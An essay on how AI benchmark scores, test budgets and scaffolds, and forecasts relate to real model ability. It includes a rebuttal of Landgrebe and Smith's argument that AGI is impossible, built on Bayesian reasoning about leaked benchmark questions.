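Poor test conditions can hide much of a model's ability. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% on CORE-Bench Hard with one scaffold and 77.8% with another. Tight budgets have a similar effect. If a model needs at least $40 worth of tokens for each of half the tasks in a test, and the tester stops every attempt at $30, the model can't score above 50%. The Center for AI Safety set its limits so that agents would rarely reach them. Testers who can't afford this can at least report how many attempts ran out of money or time, so that readers don't mistake those failures for a lack of ability.

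Published studies often test old models. METR's study of pull requests came out in March 2026, and the newest model in it was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as recent coverage of METR's work suggests, models from a year ago have horizons about a tenth as long as today's. The participant who described holding back tasks from METR's first trial warned in 2025 that citing the 19% slowdown even three months later would be a mistake. Such studies remain good evidence of how test scores and real work can diverge, but poor evidence of what current models can't do.

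Forecasts have also tended to be too low. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most people had expected too little progress, though the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd himself had forecast that models would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

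Some of that difference may come from corrections to the test, since Epoch AI's update addressed errors in 42% of the problems in the first three tiers. But even if models had failed all of those problems, solving 94% of the others would have given them a score of about 55%.

One reason for such errors is that scores don't rise in a straight line. In item response theory, the relation between ability and score is S-shaped. Suppose all the items are equally hard, and a model family that starts at 5% gains 1.5 units of ability every six months:

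| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 5% | 19% | 51% | 83% |
| Straight line through the first two scores | 5% | 19% | 33% | 47% |

The forecast is far too low, even though the model family improves at a constant rate. Near the top of the scale, the curve flattens and a straight-line forecast is too high.

Predicted dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people, have moved closer too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The same respondents' median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, so the answers depend heavily on the question.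 Forecasters who repeatedly revise their dates in the same direction were probably reacting too slowly to the evidence. The latest dates could still be wrong, and Sarma and colleagues point out that very few forecasts of this kind have come due, which makes it hard to know whom to trust.

### Do flawed benchmarks count against general ability?

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is impossible. Their main argument, which isn't about benchmarks, is that computers can only carry out mathematical models and that no mathematics can adequately model the complex system that produces human intelligence. Because human affairs keep changing in ways that past data don't capture, a system trained on those data isn't guaranteed to do well in the future. In effect, they claim that the fifth premise always fails for general intelligence, because the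 conditions of use never stay close enough to those of the test.

A score guarantees nothing about how a model will perform in new conditions, and the same is true of tests for people. A medical exam doesn't guarantee that a doctor will cope with a disease nobody has seen before, but it is still useful because doctors who pass probably cope better than people who fail.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that rising scores, which some people cite as evidence of general ability, are good evidence only if the benchmarks are valid. They list many of the known problems with benchmarks, including contamination, the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified and the private testing on Chatbot Arena. They conclude that the empirical case for general intelligence is much weaker than it looks.

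Passing a test is evidence that a model has an ability, but leaked questions weaken that evidence. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability passes a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it passes 10% of the time. If the model passes, the odds that it has the ability are 9 to 1, or 90%. Now suppose leaked questions let a model without the ability pass 60% of the time. After a pass, the odds are only 3 to 2, or 60%.

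The leak makes a pass much weaker evidence that a model has the ability, but it doesn't make a pass evidence that the model lacks it. That would be true only if models with the ability passed less often than models without it. Landgrebe and Smith accept this. They write that the failures of SWE-bench Verified don't show "that capability is absent", and that the audits don't support their claim of impossibility.

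Some of their evidence is also out of date. They contrast scores above 70% on SWE-bench Verified with about 23% on the newer SWE-bench Pro, and attribute part of the gap to harder tasks. But the 23% dates from 2025, and the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3% by the time they wrote. Even allowing for the broken tasks, readers who see only the 23% will underestimate what current models can do.

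A larger weakness is the assumption that benchmark scores are the only evidence of ability. Six weeks after Landgrebe and Smith's paper, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The model couldn't have memorized a proof because none existed, and the computer check didn't depend on an answer key that could be wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's prediction that models won't cope with text sequences missing from their training data.

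They could reply that mathematics is a closed system with fixed rules, a kind they agree computers can handle, and that a proof isn't evidence of how models would perform in open-ended situations such as a long conversation or a business negotiation. This would protect their main thesis from the proof, but they would have to concede that models can do original work in at least one demanding field.

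The proof is also poor evidence of how reliable the model is in everyday use. It shows what Claude could do on one problem with a mathematician's guidance and a program that could reject every invalid step. Someone who asks the same model to summarize a lease usually makes one attempt and has no such program, so they may not notice if the summary omits a clause.
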